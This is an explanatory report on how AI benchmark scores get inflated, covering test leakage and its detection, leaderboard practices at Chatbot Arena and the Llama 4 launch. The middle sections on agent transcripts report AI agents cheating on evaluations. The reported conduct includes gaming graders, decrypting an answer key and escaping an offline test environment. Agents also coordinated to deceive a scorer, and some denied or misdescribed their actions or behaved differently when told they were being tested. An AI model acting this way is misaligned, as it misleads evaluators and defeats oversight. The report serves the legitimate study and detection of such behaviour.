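A developer can also prepare a model for a test without using any of its questions, for instance by training it on thousands of other multiple-choice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied this effect in 56 base models. Among models trained with the same amount of computing, those trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. When the researchers gave every model the same extra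 training on tasks of the same type, the older models improved much more, and the gap shrank to half a point on both benchmarks.

Leaked questions could not easily explain this pattern. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no advantage when the test took the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. When the same questions used MMLU's format, with lettered options, the newer models led by 12 and 11 points. They had become better at multiple-choice tests, but not necessarily more knowledgeable.

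Unequal practice at multiple choice is a bigger problem for the defence based on rankings than leaked questions are. Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2 and an older family, Pythia, but after equal preparation all three did about equally well relative to the computing used to train them. Xiao and Cheng's method would not detect the advantage a model gets from such practice, because the advantage is the same on reworded multiple-choice questions.

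Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say that training on the test task is "not a malpractice". They compare it with altitude training, which helped some runners at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City and which the organisers did not ban afterwards. They would allow it and give all models the same preparation before comparing them.

The comparison holds for the practice itself, since the resulting ability is real and users may want it. A company's description of the result can still mislead, though. The company can truthfully say that its new model answers more MMLU questions than the old one, but it needs other evidence to say that the model knows more.

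### How testers look for leaks

Developers usually search their training data for runs of words that also occur in the test, but this misses reworded questions. OpenAI researchers used such a search to remove MATH problems from the training data for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) and conceded that rephrased versions posted online are hard to detect. For Gemini 2.5, Google added software that compares meaning as well as wording, but its report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), still describes leakage as "a persistent challenge". Outsiders cannot run these searches unless the developer publishes its training data.

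Some benchmark authors put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that should appear nowhere else, in their files. Developers can then discard any document containing the string, and a model that can recite it has evidently trained on such a document. This method fails when somebody copies the questions to another website without the string, and it depends on developers using the filter.

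Order tests rely on the questions in a benchmark file being in an arbitrary order. A model that has never seen the file should be no more likely to produce the published order than a shuffled one. When given HumanEval's problem 66, ERNIE went on to write out problems 67 to 70 in sequence, including a spelling mistake in the original, which is very hard to explain unless it had trained on a copy of the file. But an order test would not detect a model that trained on the questions in shuffled order. The statistical version also requires the probabilities that a model assigns to each word, which companies often don't disclose.

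Comparing a model's scores on original and reworded questions requires no access to the training data. But Xiao and Cheng found that this comparison caught none of the eight models whose makers had trained them on the reworded questions. Detecting those models required a third set of newly written questions. *CleanScore* (2026) found a similar limit after training four models on the public wording of 100 questions and measuring how much of the resulting gain a comparison with rewordings would detect. It concluded that a clean result rules out a gain that depends on the exact wording, but is much weaker evidence against contamination in general.

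Testers can also read what a model writes as it works. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computer tasks, grades answers with hidden tests. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and does not mention vocal ranges, but the hidden test checks them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, and the model gave all four ranges correctly. The paper also found apparent knowledge of hidden rules in 14% of tasks while the model was working normally, compared with 2% for its predecessor. An automatic judge counted these cases, so some may be good guesses.

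Confirming that a test leaked does not show how much the leak changed a model's score. *LeakScale* (2026) points out that a model may train on a question without answering it any differently. When a model's training data is secret, Angulo and colleagues therefore accept "unknown" as an honest answer to whether the test leaked.

### Five routes and the safeguards they defeat

In an August 2026 paper, Angulo and colleagues classify contamination by the safeguard that fails to stop it. This is more useful to someone reading a score than classifying it by detection method, because it shows which problems remain after the developer takes a given precaution.

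| Type | What reaches the model | What prevents it | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The question itself, in any wording | Keeping the test private, or removing its questions from the training data | |
| Derivative | The document on which the question is based | Checking sources, or asking questions that combine several | Keeping the test private |
| Temporal | The outcome that the question asks the model to predict | Asking about events that happen after the training data ends | Checking sources |
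| Distributional | Many questions with the same pattern | Changing names and numbers, or generating new questions | Writing new questions to an old template |
| Acquired | The answer, which the model finds during the test | Isolating the model and reading its transcripts | Any precaution with the training data |

A company that says it used a private test has ruled out only direct contamination. Suppose a hospital commissions a secret test based on published case reports. The questions cannot leak, but a model may have been trained on the reports and could recall the diagnosis without reasoning about the patient.

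The categories are hard to apply consistently. Two outside coders applied the accompanying checklist to 29 documents, and their median agreement score was 0.21, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. An auditor could use the checklist as a set of questions to ask a developer, but could not yet rely on it to classify cases.

### OpenAI and SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is especially prone to direct contamination because its bug reports and fixes were on the web before the benchmark existed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) sets out the evidence behind the company's decision to stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

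OpenAI used GPT-5 to test what its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had memorized about every task. GPT-5 had the correct fix and 15 turns to draw out memorized details, while another model checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. Each of the three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini reproduced a fix and its line numbers from a prompt containing little more than the task's identification number.

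OpenAI doesn't say for how many tasks this worked or how much it raised any model's score. One clue to the size of the effect is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. Those tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, and the best published score had risen by only 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. If memory explains most of the 31 successes, it could account for up to all of that apparent progress.

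The benchmark also had flaws that lowered scores. OpenAI's engineers examined 138 tasks that an earlier model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. That rate applies only to the difficult tasks the company chose to examine, but at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks were flawed. These flaws made memorisation more valuable, because a model that remembered the original fix could pass tasks that an equally able model without that memory would fail.

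OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer signs of leakage. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken. By then, the best score on its public part had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

### What the developer knew

None of these experiments can establish whether a developer knew about a leak. Suppose an outsider finds that Northfield's Larch recites GPQA questions in order. A web crawler may have picked up a copy of the file, or a supplier may have included it in data that Northfield bought. Northfield may have trained Larch on text from another model that had seen the test, or on conversations in which users tried the questions on Larch. Or an engineer may have added the file to raise the score. Larch would recite the same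 questions in every case. To tell the cases apart, an investigator would need Northfield's filtering logs, purchase records and internal messages.

The experiment on Baidu's ERNIE is strong evidence that test questions were in the training data, but it does not show how they got there or whether anyone at the company knew.

Published documents show that developers know about the risk of contamination in general, and some have estimated its effect on their own models. As Bordt and colleagues note, Meta estimated in its Llama 3 report that contamination could have raised scores by up to 8 points on one benchmark and 14 on another. OpenAI concluded in its GPT-4 report that contamination had very little effect overall. A company that publishes an estimate like Meta's has at least warned its readers. Since OpenAI's announcement in February 2026, any developer that quotes a SWE-bench Verified score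 without comment will also find it hard to claim it didn't know about the risk, although knowing about the risk is different from knowing that its own model had memorised the answers.

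## Transcript reviews of agents that find the answers during a test

A model may find the answers to a benchmark while it takes the test, so a developer can publish a false score even after removing every test question from its training data. This risk arises when the model works as an agent, using tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out a task in many steps. It remains even if the benchmark was written after the model finished training. The evidence is in the transcript, which logs the agent's instructions and everything it wrote and did. Often only the developer has the transcript.

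The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, divides the problem into two types. In solution contamination, the agent gets information it would not have in the situation the test imitates. For instance, an agent asked to fix an old bug may look up a later version of the program that already contains the fix. In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task, for example by writing code that passes the benchmark's checks but would not work for a user.

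CAISI used an AI tool to search its old test logs for both, and people confirmed each successful case. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks without a real fix, which added 1 percentage point to its score. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, GPT-5 copied an answer from the web three times and o3 did so once. Attempts were much more common than successes. Every model tried to guess a Cybench answer at least once, but none guessed correctly.

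Sometimes the agent finds a copy of the test itself. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) ran three search agents from Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. For about 3.4% of the questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the benchmark, with answers, from Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets. To check whether those questions were simply easier, the researchers blocked the site and ran them again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%, which would change the whole score by roughly half a point. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved pages from Hugging Face, possibly because their search tools could not read its previews. A difference between two companies' scores can therefore depend on which websites their search tools can open.

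Cutting off the internet prevents much of this, and CAISI now runs its coding tests offline. But AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, allows internet access in some hacking tests because a capable human attacker would have it. Isolation can also fail. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) recounts how OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark in July 2026 escaped from their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

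### Five models on the UK's cyber tasks

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, covers five models made by OpenAI and Anthropic. In each task, the model had to break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string of characters. The rules allowed hacking only within a set scope. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside that scope or did something the rules prohibited, even if the attempt failed. AISI does not use the term to imply intent to deceive. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. Another language model read each run and flagged violations. It may have missed some, so AISI treats the measured cheating rates as lower bounds.

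The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives these cheating rates from AISI's charts: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Each model had 475 runs, so a gap of a point or two could be chance. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating, and suspects that training methods matter more.

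In the most extreme case, AISI had misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve. The model being tested wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's testing system, and set off a security alert.

AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models did not consistently acknowledge their conduct, and they described it as wrong less than half of the time. Some acknowledged the action but said it was permitted, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most models would not admit to doing anything wrong, but AISI's figure is a share of answers, not a count of models.

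All these figures are for attempts to cheat. AISI staff read transcripts by hand before they publish a capability result, and to the best of their knowledge, cheating has not inflated any published result. The study is therefore evidence that unreviewed scores are at risk, but it gives little indication of how many published scores are wrong.

### Optional shortcuts in BaitBench

Companies also use agents to do machine-learning research, including tuning other models. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) tested whether such agents produce inflated scores when they could work honestly. They wrote three prediction tasks with a planted shortcut that raises the score on a public test set but fails on a hidden one.

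In one task, data from the same source, such as a single user, appears in both the training set and the public test set. The agent can look up that user's earlier values instead of learning a pattern that would hold for new users. In a second task, public test items have near-copies in the training data. In a third, the labels are coin flips, so the honest result is 50% accuracy.

Seven agents each attempted 180 runs. In half of the runs, the instructions prohibited relying on leaks, duplicates and similar shortcuts. Two language models judged whether each final solution depended on such a shortcut, and the table gives the percentage of runs in which they found that it did.

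| Agent | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9 | 73.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8 | 62.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1 | 59.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5 | 21.1 |
| All | 60.2 | 54.0 |

Kimi's low rate is misleading because it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. In its other runs, the rate was 46.8%. The judges agreed in 93.6% of cases, and a third judge from a different company's model family gave a similar overall rate. Agents took the shortcut much more often in the first two tasks (82.5% and 72.5%) than in the coin-flip task (16.3%).

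Whether the runs without the rule count as cheating is debatable. The instructions made the public score the goal, and looking up a known user's history is normal in products with returning users. The runs with the rule are better evidence of cheating, since the agents were warned against these specific shortcuts and the rate was still above half.

An engineer who lets such an agent tune a model and publishes the resulting score may unintentionally report the effects of leakage. But reading the transcript would often have revealed a warning. In the runs where both judges found cheating, six of the seven agents showed awareness of the problem at least 88% of the time.

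### Lower rates in newer models

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a comparison of 20 models on 25 scenarios of ordinary work. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

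The margins of error are wide, with Faisal reporting a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. Faisal also notes that Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself. Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes conduct that has little to do with benchmark scores, such as deleting another team's files to free up space. Its rates are therefore not comparable with AISI's or BaitBench's, and do not prove that the newest models cheat less on those tasks.

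A model may also behave differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) took a task with a tempting shortcut and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is real, Fable's scores on recognisable benchmarks would be more trustworthy, but a low cheating rate on such a benchmark would be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

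### How the treatment of cheating changes a score

BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find obscure facts on the web, so it cannot run offline. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) is an AI-generated summary of an incident in which Anthropic's model inferred that it was being evaluated, identified the benchmark and decrypted the answers.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that in March 2026, a month after publication, the company ran an improved detection system over the BrowseComp results. The system flagged three further unintended solutions in the best run by a single agent. Anthropic marked them wrong, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a team of agents, the system flagged 11. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions. The agents still got eight right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.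 Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the score to about 85.9%, a drop nearly four times as large.

Both treatments are defensible. A rerun estimates what the agents can do without the leak, while marking the answer wrong means that agents can't gain from cheating. Anthropic disclosed its choice, so readers can judge it. But the company rechecked only the best single-agent setup, so other results on the same chart may still include leaked answers. In February, it had made a similar correction, lowering a score on Humanity's Last Exam from 53.1% to 53.0%.

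The effect was far larger when METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates the length of software task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by the time a skilled person needs. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted the cheating runs as failures, as it usually does, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

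METR considers none of the three figures robust, and the interval around the middle one runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. But a buyer or regulator who saw only the 270-hour figure would form a very different view of the model from one who saw only the 11.3-hour figure. Whether somebody had read the transcripts was therefore material in this case.

### What a reviewer can find

Transcripts are best at showing where an answer came from. If an agent opened a page containing the solution just before submitting it, the log will include that step. Publishing transcripts also lets outsiders check them. After users discovered that agents could see later versions of the code in SWE-bench Verified, they reviewed the logs on its leaderboard to assess the effect on results.

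Reviewers learn less about why an agent did something than about what it did. Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions in AISI's study, according to The Decoder, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the violation in 40% of cases. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Reviewers can still see the actions when the reasoning is missing, but a model that memorised the answer in training may take no suspicious action.

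An agent's own account can also mislead. When peralice first skimmed Fable 5.2's flagged runs, the model's descriptions of its work made the automatic grader seem at fault. But the code turned out to use different numbers from the ones the model had described.

The number of transcripts is another obstacle. If Northfield tests 12 variants of Larch on 500 tasks with five attempts each, it has 30,000 transcripts. Reading them at ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours. A small random sample may miss the cheating. If 1% of runs contain successful cheating, a sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of including none of those runs.

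CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* therefore suggests that AI tools search all the transcripts and people check what the tools flag. CAISI combines the verdicts of several models and gives them the intended solution to compare against. It also had to rewrite its own rules, because reviewers cannot consistently apply a rule that forbids things CAISI considers reasonable. One prompt, for example, had forbidden agents to look up "any additional information" about a software flaw, although CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download the program's source code.

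### Whether a developer must look

Suppose Northfield keeps its transcripts, never examines them and publishes a score that turns out to include copied answers. An auditor would ask whether Northfield made an honest error or was reckless, in the everyday sense of disregarding a known risk.

Northfield could reply that it built the test in good faith and did not tell the model to cheat. CAISI encourages transcript review but does not require it, and the methods are still new. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a recent joint paper with AISI and other evaluators on how to build and validate review tools. Even a careful review misses cases, and most corrections that developers have published are small.

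The auditor could answer that Northfield knew enough to search its transcripts for cheating. Han and colleagues published their warning in August 2025, and CAISI followed in December. By July 2026, AISI had caught every model in its study attempting to cheat. Only Northfield held the transcripts, and AISI and Meridian Labs had built an open-source tool for searching such records. Excusing a developer that did not search would also reward it for not searching, because a competitor that did would have to lower its own score.

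For agent tests with internet access, the auditor now has the better argument. That argument is strongest when the developer advertises a narrow lead, because copied answers can raise a score by half a point or more. Northfield could answer much of it by stating beside the score that nobody had reviewed the transcripts. As with leaks in training data, missing a few cases after a careful search would be an error, but publishing a score known to include copied answers would be more than an error.

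## Leaderboard records from Chatbot Arena and the Llama 4 release

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by popular vote, so it has no answer key for a model to memorise or look up. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site began as an academic project in 2023, and its ranking soon became very influential with the press and AI companies. Its operators later renamed it LMArena and then Arena. Because anyone can use the site, outsiders could see which models developers were testing there, including some that never reached the public ranking.

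### From votes to ratings

The Arena ranks AI models with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that is also used to rank players in sports and online games. A simple win rate would overrate a model that happened to face weak opponents. The formula gives each AI model a positive strength, π, and puts the chance that model A beats model B at π_A / (π_A + π_B). The operators' software then finds the strengths that best fit all the votes.

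Suppose voters prefer Larch to a rival, Alder, 60% of the time, and prefer Alder to a third model, Birch, two thirds of the time. Larch is then 1.5 times as strong as Alder, and Alder is twice as strong as Birch. That makes Larch three times as strong as Birch, so the formula predicts that Larch would win 75% of votes between them, even if voters have never compared the two.

The leaderboard converts strengths to a scale like chess ratings, on which a model ten times as strong as another scores 400 points more. Larch would be about 70 points above Alder and 190 above Birch. A model that leads another by 17 points, which can be a difference of several places on the leaderboard, wins only 52.4% of the votes between them.

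The prediction about Larch and Birch is sound only if voters ask similar questions throughout and the votes for each model are a fair sample. A chain of comparisons must also link every model to every other.

### Meta's 27 private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) audited 243 models from 42 developers, using records of about two million votes. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, an AI developer that competes on the leaderboard. The paper discloses this and explains that the study grew out of Cohere's experience. In November 2024, the company asked the leaderboard's operators why one of its models was appearing less often than proprietary ones, and learned during the discussions that some developers were privately testing several variants.

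In a private test, voters see an unreleased model under a codename. The developer gets the results and can withdraw the model without anyone publishing its score. The operators leave these tests out of the vote records they release, so Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 votes from the site themselves between January and March 2025. They asked the codenamed models which company had made them, and attributed a model to a company if it kept naming that one.

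They found 27 variants this way from Meta in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google before it released Gemma 3. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's leaderboard for models that handle images, bringing its total to 43. The startup Reka had one, and academic labs had none.

The count is approximate because a model may name the wrong maker. The sample covers only three months, which included the run-up to a big Meta launch, and other companies may have tested as heavily at other times. But the operators confirmed that Meta had tested in private. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a press report from the time, quotes them as saying they "helped Meta with pre-release testing for Llama 4", as they had helped many others.

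Singh and colleagues suspect that developers were already testing several variants privately at once in November 2024. Google took first place on the 14th, OpenAI took it on the 20th, and Google regained it on the 21st with another version. They think a developer could hardly manage this otherwise. The inference is reasonable, but they have no vote records from private tests in that period.

To measure the benefit of private testing, Cohere entered two identical copies of its model Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators that they were the same. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Because the copies were identical, only luck can explain the gap. Cohere also entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. They scored 1097 and 1059, and nine models ranked between them.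 This gap may also reflect a real preference among voters.

Singh and colleagues then simulated a developer whose variants have true scores averaging 1200. Picking the best of ten raised the expected score by about 100 points. The size of the gain depends almost entirely on how much the variants differ, and a 100-point gain requires a standard deviation of about 65 points in their true scores.

### Unequal shares of votes and data

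Each vote also gives developers data on what people ask and which answers they like. The table shows how much of this data went to each type of model, and what share of the models of each type the operators had retired or almost stopped showing to voters. Open-weight models are ones that anyone can download, and fully open-source models come with more permissive licences.

| Type of model | Share of data | Models removed |
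|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 61.4% | 80% |
| Open-weight | 29.7% | 87.8% |
| Fully open-source | 8.8% | 89% |

These shares look less lopsided relative to the number of models. The study counts 83 open-weight and 41 fully open-source models. If the other 119 were proprietary, they made up 49% of the models and received 61% of the data. The concentration among companies is more striking. Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI received 20.4%.

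Developers get different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena partly because the operators show some models more often than others. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of all votes, while no Reka model ever exceeded 3.3%. Private testing also increases a developer's share. Cohere collected 5.9% of the questions with one variant on the site and 19.4% with three. Developers who run a model on their own servers also see every question put to it, while those who use someone else's servers can request only 20% of the data.

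The operators' public list of retired models had 47 entries, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 models had almost disappeared from the voting without an announcement. Removing models can distort the ranking as well as the supply of data. A retired model keeps the rating it earned on older questions, but the mix of questions changes over time. Questions in Russian, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of questions, retiring one model halfway through altered the final order. The simulation shows that such errors are possible, but not that they changed any real model's rank.

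### Training on Arena data

Singh and colleagues also tested whether the data helps a developer climb the ranking. They gave three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model the same amount of extra training, varying only the share of the training data that came from the Arena. They compared each version with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge.

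| Arena data in the extra training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Arena data therefore made the model better at the kind of questions Arena users ask, without making it more knowledgeable. This resembles training on the test task, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider legitimate. But a developer with one month's questions has also seen part of the next month's test, because 7.3% of the questions that Cohere's models received in December 2024 came up again word for word in January 2025.

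The experiment shows what a developer could gain. Singh and colleagues think companies probably use the data this way, but they have no direct evidence that any particular company does.

### The operators' reply

In a point-by-point response to the paper, Arena denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer may test as many variants as it likes if the site has capacity, and that large companies test more because they build more models. By its count, which includes image models, it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as companies like OpenAI and xAI.

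Arena also denied that the policy was secret, since its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. Simon Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted the passage on anonymous testing that April. The passage allows developers to test unreleased models, but it doesn't mention entering many variants of the same one. A small lab could have read the rules in 2024 without realising that a rival might enter 27 variants. In its reply, Arena promised to make the rule on multiple variants explicit.

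The operators' main defence was that private testing helps developers find the version people like best. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, they wrote that if testing and data help models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing".

Arena rejected the simulated gain of 100 points because Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that this gain disappears as new votes arrive. Its estimate is plausible, because if 50 equally good variants each had 3,000 votes, the highest score would be about 14 points too high by chance.

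However, the two sides were measuring different things. Arena's 11 points are luck, which new votes will correct. The simulation picks the variant with the highest true score, so its 100 points are a real difference in how much voters like the variants, and new votes would confirm it. Arena regards such a gain as an improvement in the model, and it is one for a company that wants a likeable chatbot. But if a variant wins votes with its tone or layout, its rank rises even though it can't do anything new, and the ranking will mislead readers who take it as a measure of general ability.

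Arena also complained that the paper had omitted the margins of error for the identical copies, which were about plus or minus 20 to 27 points. The two scores' ranges overlap, so the experiment isn't evidence that the Arena measures badly. It still illustrates the problem with private testing, because a developer who receives two noisy scores for the same model can publish the higher one.

Arena first responded to that point by saying that it publishes a score only for the model that the developer releases. Willison was disappointed. He wrote that if companies can enter dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best, the site encourages them to game the ranking and hides useful information about the others. Publishing only the released model's score prevents a company from advertising one variant and releasing another, but it doesn't prevent the company from testing many variants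 and releasing the one that scores best.

The dispute over open models was mostly about definitions. Arena disputed the 8.8% figure and put the share of open models at 40.9%. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight models brings it to 38.5%. Arena said models appear at unequal rates because it shows the best ones more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience.

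Arena's objection to the 112% gain was stronger. ArenaHard uses fixed questions and a machine judge, so the experiment involved no human votes. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's, but a correlation across many models does not show that a model trained on Arena questions would gain as much with human voters.

### Changes to the paper and the rules

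Singh and colleagues revised *The Leaderboard Illusion* in May 2025. They added margins of error to the results for Cohere's models and lowered the simulated gain from testing 20 variants to about 50 points, although one summary in the revision still gave the old figure. The paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference later that year. Its abstract now ties the 112% gain to ArenaHard and no longer names any company, but it keeps the 27 variants, the shares of data and the claim that open models are removed more often. Their conference slides from December still presented all four main findings, on private testing, unequal data, training on that data and removals.

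*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended that Chatbot Arena's operators make five changes. The table compares these with the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as updated on 30 April 2026.

| Change requested | Rule in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Only the developer sees private results, and it can withdraw a variant |
| Limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time | All developers may test several, within the site's capacity |
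| Remove open and proprietary models at equal rates | No such requirement |
| Show models according to how uncertain their ratings are | Usually equal chances, with more for new and leading models |
| List all removed models | A public list of retired models |

Arena has therefore become more open about its own decisions, but developers can still keep their unsuccessful variants secret. A reader of the leaderboard can't tell whether a model was the only one its developer tested or the best of 27. Private tests are common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts over 300, alongside about 400 public models.

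Arena's rules now give some protection against lucky scores. If a developer tested a model anonymously before release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This is stricter than the plan in Arena's 2025 reply, which covered only developers that had tested more than ten variants in parallel. Arena also says it weights votes so that showing some models more often doesn't bias the scores. This addresses one statistical objection, but developers of popular models still get more data.

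### The Llama 4 launch

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* announced two models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. In its launch statement, which Willison reproduces, Meta praised Maverick's ratio of performance to cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". The Arena takes its scale from Elo, the chess rating system. The score put the experimental version second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to the newsletter article *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*.

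Testers soon noticed that this was not the Maverick people could download. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta had labelled the Arena version as optimised for conversation. The downloadable model came 32nd when the operators added it. The Decoder, which reported this ranking a week after the launch, cautioned that score gaps between models are often marginal. Maverick did better on benchmarks with fixed answers. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models Epoch AI was tracking at the time.

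Meta said it experiments with many variants. According to AINews' *Meta's Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings*, a spokesperson told TechCrunch that the Arena entry was one of these, a version tuned for chat. The Arena's rules did not expressly forbid customised versions, according to heise online.

In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Chatbot Arena's operators nonetheless said that Meta had not interpreted their policy as they expected developers to, and that it should have stated plainly that it had customised the model to please voters. They released the results of more than 2,000 of the model's contests for public review and promised to tighten their rules.

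Meta's launch statement mentioned an experimental version, so a careful reader could tell that a special version had earned the 1417 score, but not that this version was unavailable or that the released model would do much worse. The statement also used the score to support a claim about Maverick's value for money, although the people weighing that claim would be paying to run a different model.

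The episode is also hard to reconcile with the operators' assurance, a few weeks later, that they had only ever published results for publicly available models. The experimental Maverick held second place although nobody could download it. More votes would not have corrected the ranking, because voters did prefer that version. Customers would have needed to know that it was different from the released model. The current rules address this more directly by requiring a developer that shows a model on the site shortly before releasing it to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. Arena will remove the model from the leaderboard if they differ.

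A more serious allegation, about ordinary benchmarks, came from an anonymous post on a Chinese website, described in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*. The writer, supposedly a Meta employee who had resigned, claimed that managers had suggested mixing test sets into the final stage of training. Nobody has confirmed this. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who headed generative AI at Meta, called such claims "simply not true", according to ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*. The Arena affair doesn't support the allegation, because a company can tune a model to please voters without using a test set.

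Researchers reacted more with embarrassment than with sanctions. Singh and colleagues called the gaming of Arena scores by leading companies "a new low for the AI research field". Reiter (2025), a computer scientist who has long written about evaluation, thought it a shame that academics go along with such leaderboards instead of insisting on more meaningful tests. The operators publicly rebuked Meta and added a second entry to the leaderboard.

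### LeCun's statement

In January 2026 the Financial Times published an interview with Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist. He said Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team "used different models for ...", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. He added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was "really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". If so, the people responsible faced harsher consequences inside Meta than the field ever imposed on the company.

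LeCun was senior enough to hear what had happened, but he did not lead the team that built Llama 4. He was also leaving to launch a startup, and The Decoder describes the interview as a broad attack on Meta's AI operation. These are reasons to want confirmation from someone who ran the tests, though they don't make his statement false.

The remark about different models may refer only to the experimental chat version on the Arena, which was already public knowledge. Or it may mean that Meta also used specialised variants for the mathematics, coding and other scores in its launch table. That would be much worse for Meta, because no single model would have had the abilities that the table appeared to show. Fortune (2026) adopts something close to this second reading, reporting that Meta later admitted using unreleased versions, each tuned for particular tasks, to raise its scores in those areas.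 In April 2025, the company had acknowledged only one version tuned for chat.

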